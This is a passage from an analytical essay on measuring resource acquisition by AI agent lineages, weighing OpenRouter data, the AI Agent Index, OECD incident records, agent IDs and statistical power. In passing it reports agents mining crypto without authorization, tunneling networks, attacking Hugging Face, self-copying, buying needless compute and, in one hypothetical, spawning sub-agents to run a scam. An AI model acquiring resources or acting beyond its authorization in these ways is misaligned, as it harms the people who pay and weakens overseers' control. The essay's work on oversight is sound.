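Token share has a particular weakness as a measure of population share because tokens require computing power and are therefore a resource themselves. Suppose two lineages have 500 agents each and use equal numbers of tokens. If the agents of one lineage start using three times as many tokens for the same jobs, that lineage's token share rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though both lineages still have 500 agents. An observer who treats token share as population share would conclude that the lineage had spread, and would mistake a change within it for selection.

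OpenRouter could partly correct for this, since it keeps a record of each request, including the number of tokens used and whether the model called any tools. Counting requests as well as tokens would help, although a wasteful agent may also make more requests per job. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't see the text of the requests, so they couldn't tell whether a job needed as many tokens as it used.

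It is also unclear how closely OpenRouter's users resemble other AI users. Aubakirova and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenRouter, call the data representative. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, partly because the data is skewed toward models that aren't available through other services.

### The AI Agent Index and the OECD incident monitor

The AI Agent Index comes closest to a census of agent products. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 products, using public information available by December 31, 2025, but ran no behavioural tests. They also excluded systems that companies use only internally, so an observer who relied on the Index would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

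Even the public information has large gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products. Twelve products either gave customers no way to monitor usage or only told them when they had reached a limit, so some deployers may be unable to measure what their own agents consume.

The Index is more useful for checking whether lineages are separate. Nearly all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If 24 of them began buying unnecessary computing power, the behaviour could have as few as three independent origins, or one if the three developers had trained on the same text. An auditor could investigate this in products that accept several models by changing only the model. If the behaviour depends on the model, counting each product as a separate case exaggerates the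 evidence for optimization.

Incident databases record behaviour, but usually without the details that would explain it. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, summarises ROME's mining accurately. But the AI-written explanation of its classification doesn't mention ROME or mining, and is instead about a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, outages at Amazon's cloud service and toys that shared explicit material. Anyone who counts incidents by their labels would have to check the underlying reports.

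Incident counts also lack a denominator. If one agent in a million causes a reported incident each month, an increase from 10 million agents to 40 million will raise the monthly count from 10 to 40, even though no agent has become more acquisitive. To help distinguish selection from optimization, an incident record would need to give the system's version and parent, the number of similar systems in use, and whether the resource served the agent's task.

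### Identifiers that record descent

Proposed agent identifiers would fill some of these gaps. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an ID to every instance of an AI system, by which they mean roughly one chat session. The ID would contain a unique string and link to other information, including the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. If a customer trained a model further, the new system would get its own ID with a link to the original.

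In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates other agents through several companies to make the calls. Each new agent's ID links to the first agent, so police can trace the calls back to the user. The same links would let an observer follow a lineage of agents across companies, which no firm can do with its own logs alone.

A count of descendants would be better if it included only instances that went on to do some work. Chan and colleagues treat a regenerated answer as a new instance, so if every instance counted, a chatbot whose answers users keep rejecting would seem to have a very high copying rate. They tentatively suggest that a saved chat should keep its ID when a user reopens it, which at least avoids counting it twice.

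Adding up a lineage's resources across several companies is harder. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If a lineage rents machines from three cloud companies, each company may record the lineage's agents under a different local identifier, and only a shared global identifier would show that the agents belong to the same lineage.

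Users can also break the links by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, which the deployer will see as an instance with no ancestor. Chan and colleagues leave open how IDs would work for agents that people run on their own machines, where self-copying agents such as those built on OpenClaw may well run. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), services could require IDs before dealing with an agent, but IDs could be stolen. The purchases of an agent with a stolen ID would then be attributed to another lineage.

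Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, because IDs could expose users' private information. They think IDs are most justified when agents make large financial transactions or contact people. These are also two of the main ways an agent could gain money or human labour.

Adoption was still limited at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products published stable identifying information for their web traffic, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Such a signature identifies the product, but an observer would still need to know which instance sent the request and what that instance descended from.

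### Records that only deployers hold

No public source seems to combine descent, copying and resources for the same agents. Most of the missing information is private, and much of it may not exist, since a manager who copies an agent has little reason to write down which one it came from. To calculate the indicators, a firm would need to keep a few facts about each version of each agent:

- its parent or parents, and the date of copying
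- its model, instructions and spending limits
- the number of instances running each week
- what they gained, including resources charged to other accounts
- when managers retired it, and why

Firms needn't publish any of this in detail. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments and the public could learn much from summary statistics based on identifiers. For the Price equation, a firm could report four numbers for each lineage: how many agents it had at the start of a period, how many successors those agents had at the end, and the average score at both times. An outside auditor could combine these figures across firms. In this summary, selection between agents of the same lineage would count as transmission, so firms should define lineages narrowly.

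### Sample size and reporting bias

Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, examined 298 published estimates of selection and concluded that most of the studies were too small to reliably detect the selection they reported. They recommend sampling at least several hundred individuals. The number needed depends on the correlation between the trait and reproductive success, which they assume averages 0.12.

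By standard formulas, a study of 135 agents would detect a correlation of 0.12 only about 28 percent of the time, and a study of the Index's 30 products about 10 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require around 540 agents, each resulting from a separate decision rather than from bulk copying. A large firm might have enough decisions within a year, but a small one would have to pool its data with others.

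Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. With 135 agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.12 and researchers publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least 40 percent too high. Hersch and Phillips showed in simulations that this publication bias could explain why smaller studies of wild populations tend to report stronger selection. Svensson cites an average gradient of 0.16 across published studies, but notes that a small group of studies repeated over time suggests it could be as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error.

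Reporting bias is stronger for AI agents than in biology. ROME's mining set off a firewall, and the attack on Hugging Face harmed another company. An agent that rents two unnecessary machines a day does neither, and its owner may never notice. Developers also decide which of their own findings to release. Public cases will therefore over-represent dramatic acquisition by single systems, which tends to look like planning, and under-represent small habits that spread through copying. Hersch and Phillips ask biologists to publish results that aren't significant, with an estimate of how likely the study was to detect an effect. The equivalent for AI firms would be to also report audits in which agents stopped buying useless machines and regressions in which acquisitive agents had no advantage.
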